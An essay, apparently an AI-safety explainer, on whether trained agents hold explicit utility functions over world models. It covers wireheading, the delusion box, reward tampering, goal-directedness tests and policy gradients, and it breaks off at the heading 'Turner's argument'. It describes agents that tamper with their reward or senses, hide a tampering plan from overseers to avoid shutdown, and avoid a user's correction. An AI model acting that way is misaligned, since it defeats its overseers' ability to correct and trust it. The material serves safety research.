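# Will trained neural agents have an explicit utility function over a world model?

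## Utility functions defined on a world model, and what they assume

A model-based utility function scores situations by what an agent's internal model of the world implies about them, not by what its sensors report or the reward it receives. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed the idea in 2012 as a remedy for a problem that other theorists had described a year earlier: a capable agent that values its own reward signal has reason to take control of the signal instead of doing its task. Later proposals for safe agents use the same remedy or a similar one. They describe an agent with one part that predicts what will happen and a separate part that ranks the predictions.

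Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, and engineers rarely build them from a separate world model and utility function. Instead, an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts all of a network's numerical parameters together, in many small steps. Researchers disagree about whether this produces anything that works like a utility function over a world model, and the remedies depend on the answer.

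### Basic terms

An *agent* receives observations and chooses actions. Its *policy*, here a neural network, maps what it has observed to its next action. In reinforcement learning, a training process assigns a number, the *reward*, to the agent's behaviour and updates the policy to make higher-reward behaviour more likely. A *world model* is whatever in the agent predicts how the world will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones.

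Theorists usually combine a utility function and a world model as follows. The agent has a history h of all its actions and observations so far, and a belief about which observations would follow each action. For each available action, it considers the possible continuations, adds up the utility u along each one (usually counting later utility for less), weights each total by its probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total. Reinforcement learning is a special case in which u(h) is the last reward received, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) note in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. The scheme does not specify u, and most of what follows concerns what u should take as its input.

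### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what such an agent would do if it could tamper with its own senses. In their setup, every observation from the world passes through a "delusion box" before reaching the agent. The box runs a program that initially leaves observations unchanged. As part of each action, the agent can replace this program with any other, including one that ignores the world and outputs whatever the agent likes.

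An agent whose utility is its reward will program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau argue this by comparing two bounds. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects from acting without the box. Using the box is worth at least P, because the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Declining to use it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), where the second term assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects 0.8 without the box will switch to using it by the time it is about 83 percent sure the box exists, and exploration can raise its confidence above that threshold.

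Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not help if the goal is a test on observations. Such an agent programs the box to emit the shortest string of observations that passes the test. An agent that values correct predictions makes the box emit something trivially predictable. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau considered, only the one that values surprising observations keeps looking at the real world, because the output of its own program adds little to its knowledge. They argued for these results but did not fully prove them.

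Each of these agents correctly predicts what the delusion box will do and picks the action that its utility function ranks highest. Researchers call this behaviour *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) treats the reward-valuing agent with a delusion box as a precise analogue of the rat.

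The rat harmed only itself, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains why a more capable machine might be more dangerous. An agent that understands where a computer stores its reward could plan to overwrite that memory. Because people would shut it down if they discovered the plan, it would have reason to hide the plan until they could no longer stop it. This argument applies to an agent that values reward, and whether training on reward produces such an agent is a separate question.

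### Hibbard's two steps

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) starts with an everyday example. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, judges that they are reasonably happy, and cares that they are. He bases this judgement on a mental model of the dogs, informed by past observations, and not on seeing happy dogs now. A film of happy dogs would not be a substitute, because he regards it as make-believe.

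The formal proposal computes utility in two steps. First, the agent infers a model from its history h. A candidate model q is a program with internal states that produces observations in response to actions. The agent picks the q that maximizes P(h | q) × ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that the program would have produced this history, and ρ(q) is a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of program length. If two programs explain the history equally well, the agent therefore picks the shorter one.

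The agent then computes utility from the model's internal states. Let z stand for one possible history of those states, which amounts to a full account of what went on in the world, unobserved parts included. Several such accounts usually fit what the agent has seen. The utility of the history is their average, weighted by probability:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over all z.

Hibbard (2014), a later book-length treatment, uses Bayes' theorem to obtain the weights. The weight of each z is the probability that the model passes through z, given the agent's actions, times the probability that z would yield the observations the agent received, scaled so that the weights sum to 1. The agent still chooses actions by the same rule as before, except that the input to u has changed.

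To see the difference, suppose an agent's task is to get a lamp lit, and a camera reports "lamp on" or "lamp off". The agent can either pull a lever, which lights the lamp with probability 0.8, or tape a picture of a lit lamp over the camera. Without the tape, the camera is accurate. With the tape, it always reports "lamp on", but the lamp is lit with probability 0.1, since nobody is pulling the lever.

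| Action | Utility 1 if the camera reports "lamp on" | Utility 1 if the lamp in the model is lit |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tape the camera | 1 | 0.1 |

The observation-based agent tapes the camera and the model-based agent pulls the lever, though both make the same predictions. After taping, the camera reports "lamp on" whether the lamp is lit or dark, so Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the lamp is lit as (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 0.1, the same as before the report. The model-based agent therefore gives the report no weight.

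A utility function defined on the right variable can still rank plans wrongly if the world model is wrong. If the agent explained the reports it gets after taping by supposing that tape lights lamps, it would score the tape at 1 and use it. Hibbard accepts this dependence on the model, and remarks that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Recent theory suggests that the problem is hard to avoid. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the true environment implies the reverse ranking, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The same paper derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of the problem does not arise.

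### Writing a goal for a model that does not exist yet

The utility function in the lamp example referred to "the lamp in the model", which assumes that someone can identify the part of the model that represents the lamp. Sometimes a designer can do this. The rules of chess are a complete model, and the engineers of a self-driving car may define its model of the road themselves. In such cases the designer can define the goal directly in terms of the model's variables. But if an agent must learn its model, its utility function has to exist from the first time step, before the model has any variables that the designer could refer to.

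Hibbard proposes writing the utility function as a *specification*, a description that the agent matches to some structure in its world model once it has learned one. The description could consist of text, images, sounds, tables or mathematics. One of Hibbard's examples is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in the model it learns. A temporary training utility function drives the agent to explore and learn for a set number of steps, and then the mature function takes over. If the agent keeps learning after that, the match may shift as the model changes.

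The 2012 paper assumes that algorithms for the matching exist but does not explain how to do it. It acknowledges that a specification may fit nothing in the model or several things at once, in which case the agent fails or keeps exploring. A less visible failure is possible in the lamp example. A good model of the room has one variable for whether the lamp is lit and another for whether the camera image shows a lit lamp, and in normal operation the two nearly always agree. A specification made of photographs of lit lamps fits both. If it attaches to the image, the agent's utility function is model-based in form but still ranks the tape first. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds Hibbard's case against wireheading convincing and identifies how to specify u as the remaining problem.

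Hibbard gives two worked examples of the case where the match succeeds. In one, three on–off variables run through a fixed cycle, with a 1 percent chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the three and earns utility 1 whenever its action matches the unseen one. It can also overwrite both of its observations, but it chooses not to, because doing so has no benefit and would let errors accumulate unnoticed until its estimate of the unseen variable was little better than chance. In the other example, utility depends on a variable that the agent observes directly, and honest observation earns 0.875 on average, compared with 0.5 for self-delusion.

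The agent is protected in both cases because it can score well only by holding sharp and accurate probabilities about the state of the world, which requires working senses. Hibbard notes an exception for fully predictable worlds, where an agent with a finished model gains nothing from further observation. He also acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for any broad class of agents.

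### Scoring the future with the present reward function

An agent can tamper with its utility function as well as its senses. Everitt and colleagues (2016) describe a hypothetical chess-playing agent whose text interface has a bug. By submitting the right command in place of a move, the agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It then has perfect utility without playing chess, and its only remaining reason to act is to stop anyone from changing the function back.

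Schmidhuber (2003) encountered this problem in *Gödel Machines* while designing a program that could rewrite any part of its own code. The program may change even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. The general form of this idea is *current-reward-function optimization*. At each decision, the agent simulates the futures that its possible policies would lead to and scores every simulated state with its current reward function, even if that function changes in the simulation. A chess-playing agent would give a low score to a future in which it sets its utility to 1 and stops playing, because its current function still values chess. The 2016 paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent both foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

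*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the design in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from square to square. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. Walking past a square that represents the user corrects it. Two other squares hold the reward function's settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and stepping on either flips its setting between −1 and +1.

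An ordinary reward maximizer sets both to +1 and collects everything. A current-reward-function agent's behavior depends on whether it is designed to consider that a changed reward function would change its own later decisions. If it is, it protects its present function by avoiding both the user and the settings, and keeps gathering rocks. If it instead plans as though its present function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid either. It happens to walk past the user, accepts the correction, and gathers diamonds. This second agent is easier to correct than the first but less protected against accidents.

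These results rest on three assumptions, which Everitt and colleagues warn are easy to miss:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could inspect it, the agent might alter it to persuade them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction. (The agent that ignores later changes can do without this assumption.)
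- The score of a predicted moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, and not on which reward function the agent will have by then.

Current-reward-function optimization does not stop an agent from using the delusion box. Ring and Orseau observe in a footnote that a Gödel machine would use the box too, since even an intact reward function gives a high score to the false observations. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. An agent rewarded for the diamonds in view will cover the lens and go to stand in the goal area.

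Everitt and colleagues (2021) draw on Hibbard's idea that the reward function should take as input the agent's *belief state*, the internal summary from which it predicts what it will see next. Training a model to predict future observations encourages it to track where the real diamonds are, because in this gridworld the agent can clear its lens and see them again. But Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the belief state correctly, and two models can encode the same belief in different ways. For example, one may represent 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for one model would push the agent in the opposite direction if used with the other.

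*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements this design by adding a gate to a standard learning algorithm. When an experience brings a reward that the agent's learned reward model did not predict, the method simulates further training with and without that experience, then scores the two resulting policies by the agent's current estimates of reward and value. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In the paper's variant of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to +10. The standard algorithm exploited this faulty reward. The gated version performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in this gridworld, three others and three simulated robot-control tasks.

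That is good evidence for the principle, under conditions the designers arranged. They supplied the reward model as a separate component and trained it beforehand on data free of hacking; without that data, the gate made no difference. In a gridworld where stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only when the researchers also supplied a predictive model that tracked the real tomatoes.

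### The parts that both designs take for granted

Everitt and colleagues give pseudo-code for a belief-based agent that takes as inputs a predictive model, a current belief state and a reward function defined on belief states. For every possible policy, the agent predicts the beliefs that would result and adds up their rewards, then acts on the policy with the highest sum. Hibbard's agent has the same structure. Both designs assume a world model whose states another component can read, an evaluator that reads them, and an agent that chooses by comparing the evaluated predictions.

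Each part is necessary. If nothing can read the model, the goal cannot be defined in terms of what the model represents. Without an evaluator, there is no utility function. If the agent does not choose by comparing evaluated predictions, the low score of the taped camera does not affect whether it reaches for the tape.

Hibbard and Everitt's group define their agents as having these parts, and the literature has mostly been open about making this assumption. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an early text on AI risk, sets aside the reinforcement learning agents of its day and considers a future architecture with a utility function over states of affairs, citing Hibbard. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, which classifies agents by what their utility functions take as input, assumes an explicit utility function throughout, on the expectation that many training procedures will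 produce systems that search for ways to reach a goal. The 2021 paper on reward tampering covers only *outer alignment*, which is whether the training objective is a good one, not whether the trained system pursues it.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", since a policy frozen after training runs without receiving any reward. They hold that the fiction is harmless so long as treating the system as a reward optimizer predicts its behaviour well. That may be enough for prediction, but a designer who wants to change the agent's goal from the camera image to the lamp needs something inside the agent that represents the goal and can be changed.

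Engineers can build some of the parts by hand. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* points out that an agent with a built-in planner definitely plans with foresight. Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy without a built-in planner, so such planning may or may not appear, and if it does, its goal may or may not match the reward. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026) defines care for another being in terms of that being's actual state rather than a report of it. It shows in a small finite model that this definition is coherent once an agent has an internal description of who is in need and what its action would do, but calls it an open question whether a large neural network forms such a description. Nobody installs an evaluator or a comparison of predictions in a trained network either, so these also exist only if training produced them.

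## What would count as having an explicit utility function

An agent can have a utility function in two senses. It has an *as-if utility* if an observer can fit a utility function to its choices, as an economist might do with a shopper's receipts. This function describes what the agent does, but nothing inside the agent has to correspond to it. The best-known theorems about utility establish only this kind. An *explicit utility* is a part of the agent that ranks predicted outcomes and thereby decides what the agent does. Hibbard's proposal needs an explicit utility because it works by giving that part the right input.

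### As-if utility is cheap

Every policy maximizes some utility function. To construct one for a policy π, let

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Under U, an agent that follows π scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour scores higher. By this standard, a robot that twitches forever is a perfect utility maximizer, and so is a stone that lies still. But writing U down requires already knowing what the agent will do, so U can't be used to predict the agent's behaviour, and it plays no part in producing that behaviour.

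The construction works because U may depend on anything, including the action itself. Suppose a trader pays a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. If utility depends only on what the trader holds at the end, and more money is better, these trades lower utility, because the trader ends up with the same apple and three pennies less. If utility may depend on the whole history, the same trades can maximize it, since the trader might like that sequence of swaps. The claim that an agent maximizes utility therefore has little content unless we specify what the utility depends on.

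### What the representation theorems prove

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, which yield prizes with known probabilities. They assumed that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are not circular, and that they meet two further technical conditions. They proved that some utility function then describes the agent's preferences, meaning that the agent prefers lottery A to lottery B if and only if A has the higher expected utility.

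The numbers can be found by assigning the best prize utility 1 and the worst utility 0. The utility of any other prize is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that prize for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best prize and otherwise the worst. The scale is arbitrary, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is the decision whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. If getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10, carrying it has the higher expected utility, 5 compared with 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4, even though the outcomes are ranked in the same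 order. A part of an agent that only ranked outcomes from best to worst could not settle such choices.

In Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, an agent has preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows treats rain as more likely. From enough preferences of this sort, if they satisfy his axioms, Savage derived both a probability function and a utility function. The result looks like an agent with a world model and a goal, but Savage derived both from its preferences among acts.

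Neither theorem implies that the agent contains these functions. That conclusion also requires what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Reality Condition, which holds that anyone who can be represented by a probability function and a utility function really has them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) reject this step in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, pointing out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one.

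In Meacham and Weisberg's longer example, Sherlock Holmes starts out as an expected-utility maximizer. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain action would endanger her, yet he still does what keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same beliefs and desires as before the blow, which are now wrong. Meacham and Weisberg argue that ruling out such a mind requires an extra assumption about psychology, that desires necessarily control action, which is not part of the theorem. That assumption would be risky for a neural network, which could encode a ranking of outcomes that has no effect on its actions.

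Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences are equally compatible with degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and with ones that break them. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines whether such alternatives describe different psychologies or the same one in different notation.

### Behaviour does not separate the goal from the planning method

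An observer who infers a goal from behaviour has two unknowns. One is the goal, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write as a reward function R. The other is the *planner* p, the method that turns the goal into a policy. The observer sees only their product, the policy p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner leads from the one to the other. Here are two explanations of the same behaviour:

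- The agent wants the lamp lit and takes the action that serves its goal best, so it pulls the lever.
- The agent wants the lamp dark and takes the action that serves its goal worst, so it pulls the lever.

Watching the agent for longer does not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same choice in every situation. Preferring the simpler explanation does not settle the question either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward function, and by this measure the perverse explanation is longer by only a couple of minus signs. Two even stranger explanations are among the simplest. One is a planner that ignores its goal and always outputs π. The other is a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else, which is the same construction that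 made the stone a utility maximizer.

These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a human's goals and errors would be more complex than these strange ones. It would have to explain details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than it affects what they will pay for wine.

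Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually avoid this problem by assuming that the agent is roughly rational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. A negative β would describe an agent that favours the options that serve its goal worst. Researchers exclude such an agent by assumption, since no observation could rule it out.

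If an agent behaves optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, an experimenter who can design those environments at will can in principle identify its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note this result in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, but think its assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

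Looking inside a machine removes part of the ambiguity. Inspection could in principle reveal that a planner ignores its goal and so has no working evaluator. The sign of a stored value, however, is a convention. A program that stores costs and minimizes them does the same thing as one that stores benefits and maximizes them, and engineers use both. A number inside a network therefore counts as high or low utility only because of what the rest of the network does with it.

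### Five tests

Psychologists have faced a similar question about animals, such as whether a rat that presses a lever for food is pursuing the food or repeating a habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) gives two criteria for calling such an action goal-directed: it must reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the animal must want that outcome at the moment of choice.

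*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams trained animals to press a lever for a reward, then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea. He then returned the animals to the lever with no reward available, so they could not learn from experience that pressing led to something unpleasant. To respond to the change, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with their new distaste for the reward. Animals with moderate training pressed less. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) found the same with a gentler method. For the 45 minutes before the test, mice could drink the flavour they had worked for. An animal that keeps pressing at its old rate is acting from habit, which long practice tends to produce.

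A complementary experiment keeps the value of the food the same but changes the effect of pressing. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that when the experimenter begins to deliver the food whether or not the animal presses, the animal presses less. Together, the two experiments show that beliefs and wants can change separately and that both affect what the animal does.

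With a neural network, researchers can go further and alter the internal parts directly. Five tests separate an explicit utility function from things that resemble one:

- DISTINCT: An experimenter can locate the ranking of outcomes apart from the machinery that predicts them. The ranking may be a pattern spread over thousands of units, so long as one can change it without changing the predictions.
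- PREDICTIVE: The agent applies the ranking to states that it predicts, and not only to its present input.
- CAUSAL: Editing the ranking changes the agent's choices in the way the edit implies.
- GENERAL: The same ranking governs choices in different contexts, including some that the agent never met in training.
- INDEPENDENT: A change in the agent's beliefs leaves the ranking intact. If the agent learns that the lever is broken, it acts differently but still counts the same outcomes as good.

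An agent can meet most of these criteria to varying degrees, and it can pass some while failing others. Holmes after the blow to the head fails CAUSAL because he has a ranking that does not guide him.

### Four hard cases

| | DISTINCT | PREDICTIVE | CAUSAL | GENERAL | INDEPENDENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No predictions to separate it from | No | Yes | No | No beliefs to change |
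| Lookup table of chess moves | No | No | No ranking to edit | No | No |
| Chess program that searches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within chess | Only for final results |
| Person with conflicting habits | Partly | When planning | When planning | No | Partly |

A thermostat has a set point, say 20 degrees, which anyone can find and change, and changing it affects when the heating comes on. But the thermostat only compares the set point with the current temperature reading and predicts nothing. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating goes off even though the room is cold. A controller would pass PREDICTIVE if it simulated the room's temperature overnight under several heating schedules, then chose the schedule that kept the room closest to 20 degrees.

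A *lookup table* for chess would list a move for every position, each chosen by a strong chess program. No computer could store the whole table, but the idea is coherent. The table would play exactly like the program, so an observer would fit the same as-if utility to both. Yet nothing in the table would represent winning, so making it play to lose would require rewriting its entries one at a time.

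The *search program* that filled in the table generates legal moves, simulates the positions they could lead to, scores those positions, and chooses the move with the best score it can secure against the opponent's replies. If the sign of the scoring function were reversed, the program would try to lose. This is the clearest case of explicit utility, but the scores also depend on beliefs about what helps a player win. The program cannot search to the end of most games, so it scores unfinished positions by rules of thumb, such as counting a rook as five pawns. If a rule change let rooks move only one square at a time, that value should fall, even though the goal would still be to win. The score for rooks therefore fails INDEPENDENT, while the ranking of win over draw over loss passes.

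Many reinforcement learning methods train a network to estimate how much reward will follow from the present situation. Such an estimate mixes a goal with predictions, as the score for rooks does. A researcher who finds a signal inside an agent that rises when things are going well therefore has not yet found the agent's goal.

A *person with conflicting habits* may compare prices for weeks before choosing a bicycle, because he is trying to save money, but buy a coffee every morning without thinking about it. If his savings target changes, he may choose a different bicycle, but he will probably still buy the coffee. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes people with weak wills as maximizing utility over what happens in the world in some mental states and acting from habit in others. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the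 two modes differ in whether the person or animal has the goal in memory while acting, and a change of context can switch behaviour between them. Emotion can also interrupt a plan. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people who know cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk.

The person has explicit goals for some decisions but fails GENERAL overall. A trained network might be similar, so even if one of its decisions passes the tests, that does not show how it makes the others.

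### Three agents that pull the lever

In the earlier example of the room with the lamp, the lever and the camera, suppose that during training the lever always lights the lamp and the camera is always accurate. Three agents have learned to pull the lever. The *lamp agent* values the lamp being lit. The *picture agent* values a camera image that shows a lit lamp. The *habit agent* values neither, and pulls the lever whenever it is in the room. All three behave identically in training and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour one over another.

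The following situation would distinguish the three agents. Someone disconnects the lever and installs a switch that lights the lamp 80 percent of the time. The agent can again tape a picture of a lit lamp over the camera. All three agents have had a chance to learn these facts.

| Agent | In training | Dead lever, new switch, tape available | After an edit that reverses the value of a lit lamp |
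|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp agent | Pulls the lever | Presses the switch | Tries to keep the lamp dark |
| Picture agent | Pulls the lever | Tapes the camera | No change |
| Habit agent | Pulls the lever | Pulls the dead lever | Nothing to edit |

Both changes are needed. If the lever still worked, pulling it would always give the picture agent an image of a lit lamp, so that agent would have no reason to prefer the tape. The habit agent would pull the lever as usual. If the switch replaced the lever but no tape were offered, the test would identify the habit agent but not the picture agent, because the switch would be the best way to get either a lit lamp or a picture of one.

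The test can mislead if the lamp agent wrongly believes that tape lights lamps, so the experimenter has to check what each agent predicts as well as what it does. The test also does not cover every rival explanation. An agent might value lit lamps only in rooms that resemble the training room. Another might value pulling levers for its own sake, and in this room it would behave just like the habit agent. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives a formal example of two agents that behave identically but decide by different mechanisms. If the agent that values pulling levers also cares about pulling them in the future, it should plan for that by repairing a broken lever or looking for another one, which a habit alone would not lead it to do.

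### Is a goal a fact about the agent or about its interpreter?

The five tests assume that there is something inside the agent to find, which some philosophers deny. Daniel Dennett treats attributing beliefs and desires to a system as a strategy for predicting it, which he calls the *intentional stance*. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), he answers the objection that this would give thermostats desires by saying that the attribution is warranted only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The opposing tradition holds that a desire is an inner state that causes action.

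Other philosophers want facts about the system to constrain how we interpret it. David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked how one could work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes doing the same for machines by working out a system's attitudes from the algorithm it is running, its computational states and the relevant facts about its environment.

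Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument concerns a behavioural measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which rates an agent as more directed at a goal the better we can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimizing that goal. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so the measure is zero for every mouse, including one that would run to cheese if there were any. A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and each answer raises further questions of the same kind.

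Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a network will help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. As an illustration, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because the small networks sorted data points and had no outcomes to rank, and because researchers who look for goals usually examine a network's activity while it is choosing, not its raw weights. A neuroscience result they cite is a bigger problem for the tests. Mice learning a structured task represented how far they had got in it, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that an animal need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. An agent that worked this way could be competent and persistent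 and still fail DISTINCT.

Arghal and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the weaknesses of behavioural measures, which is that researchers also have to examine internal representations. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with an unintended goal may behave well for as long as that is useful to it. Arghal and colleagues examine the internal representations of a language model that moves around a grid. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise look for internal representations separately from dispositions to act.

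Some of this dispute makes no difference to the design of safe agents. If desire requires felt pleasure, as one theory discussed in *AI Wellbeing* holds, then a machine that cannot be conscious has no desires, but its evaluator could still cause it to tape over the camera. Dennett's view is also compatible with the five tests, because two systems can be equally predictable from the intentional stance even if only one has a part that someone could edit. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful when researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

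Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to dismiss. Suppose an experimenter finds a variable in the lamp agent, reverses its value, and sees the agent start keeping the lamp off. That result is a fact about the mechanism and doesn't depend on who interprets it. But the variable may track whether the lamp is lit, whether the bulb is hot or whether the room is bright, and these always occurred together in the training room. Reversing the variable would have had the same visible effect in each case. To find out which one the agent values, the experimenter has to think of the alternatives and build a situation in which they differ, such as a bright room with an unlit lamp.

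## Why training on reward need not make reward the goal

The lamp agent, the picture agent and the habit agent all earn full reward in training, and none of them values the reward itself. A fourth agent could behave identically in the training room because it wants reward and knows that pulling the lever brings it. Ring and Orseau's reward-valuing agent is an example, and many people have expected reinforcement learning to produce agents like it. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued against that expectation in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), based on what a training step does with the reward.

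### The policy gradient

Developers who train language models by reinforcement mostly use *policy gradient* methods. The policy has parameters θ, which are the network's weights, and gives each action a in situation s a probability π(a | s). One run through a task is a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ). Training tries to raise J(θ), the average total reward over the trajectories that the policy produces. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the update in three steps:

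1. Write the average as J(θ) = Σ p(τ) × R(τ), summed over all trajectories, where p(τ) is the probability that the policy and the environment together produce τ.
2. Take the gradient ∇, the direction in which J rises fastest as θ changes. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. So ∇J(θ) = Σ p(τ) × R(τ) × ∇ log p(τ). This is an average over trajectories, so a trainer can estimate it by running the policy many times.
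3. Expand p(τ). It is a product of the chance of the starting situation, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next situation. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the others drop out.

What remains is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = average over trajectories of Σ R(τ) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over the time steps t.

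The factor ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The trainer lets the policy act, then moves the weights in that direction for each action taken, in proportion to the reward that came with it. The environment's terms dropped out in the third step, so the algorithm needs no model of how the world works, which is why such methods are called *model-free*. It also needs only the reward's numerical value, not a formula for it.

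Trainers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, so that an action becomes more likely only if it did better than expected. In one popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model answers the same question several times. Suppose two of four answers are right, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The method subtracts the mean (0.5) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (also 0.5), which gives the right answers a weight of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four answers are right, every reward equals the mean and the policy does not change.

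Another method, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict reward. That network represents expected reward, but the training algorithm uses it to compute updates, and the policy chooses actions without it.

### A policy made of two numbers

McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023), a set of lecture slides, gives the rule for a policy so small that one can follow every number. There are two actions, A and B, and the policy consists of a preference for each, H(A) and H(B), also called *logits*. The probability of A is

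π(A) = exp(H(A)) / (exp(H(A)) + exp(H(B))).

Suppose the policy takes action A and receives reward R. With learning rate α and no baseline, the update is:

- H(A) rises by α × R × (1 − π(A)).
- H(B) falls by α × R × π(B).

Let both preferences start at 0, so that each action has probability 0.50, and let α be 1.

| Reward for A | New H(A) | New H(B) | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
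| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |

The reward sets the size and direction of the update, but the policy does not store it. A reward of 1 with a learning rate of 2 also moves the probability to 0.88, so someone who inspected the policy afterwards would find the numbers 1 and −1 but could not tell which reward had produced them. If A is pulling the lever, this policy is the simplest form of the habit agent. It now usually pulls the lever, though it has no representation of the lamp, the camera or the reward.

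A large network has room for all of those representations, and training may well create them. Training adjusts the network towards higher expected reward, but the update rule alone does not guarantee that the network will represent reward or use that representation to choose actions.

### Turner's argument

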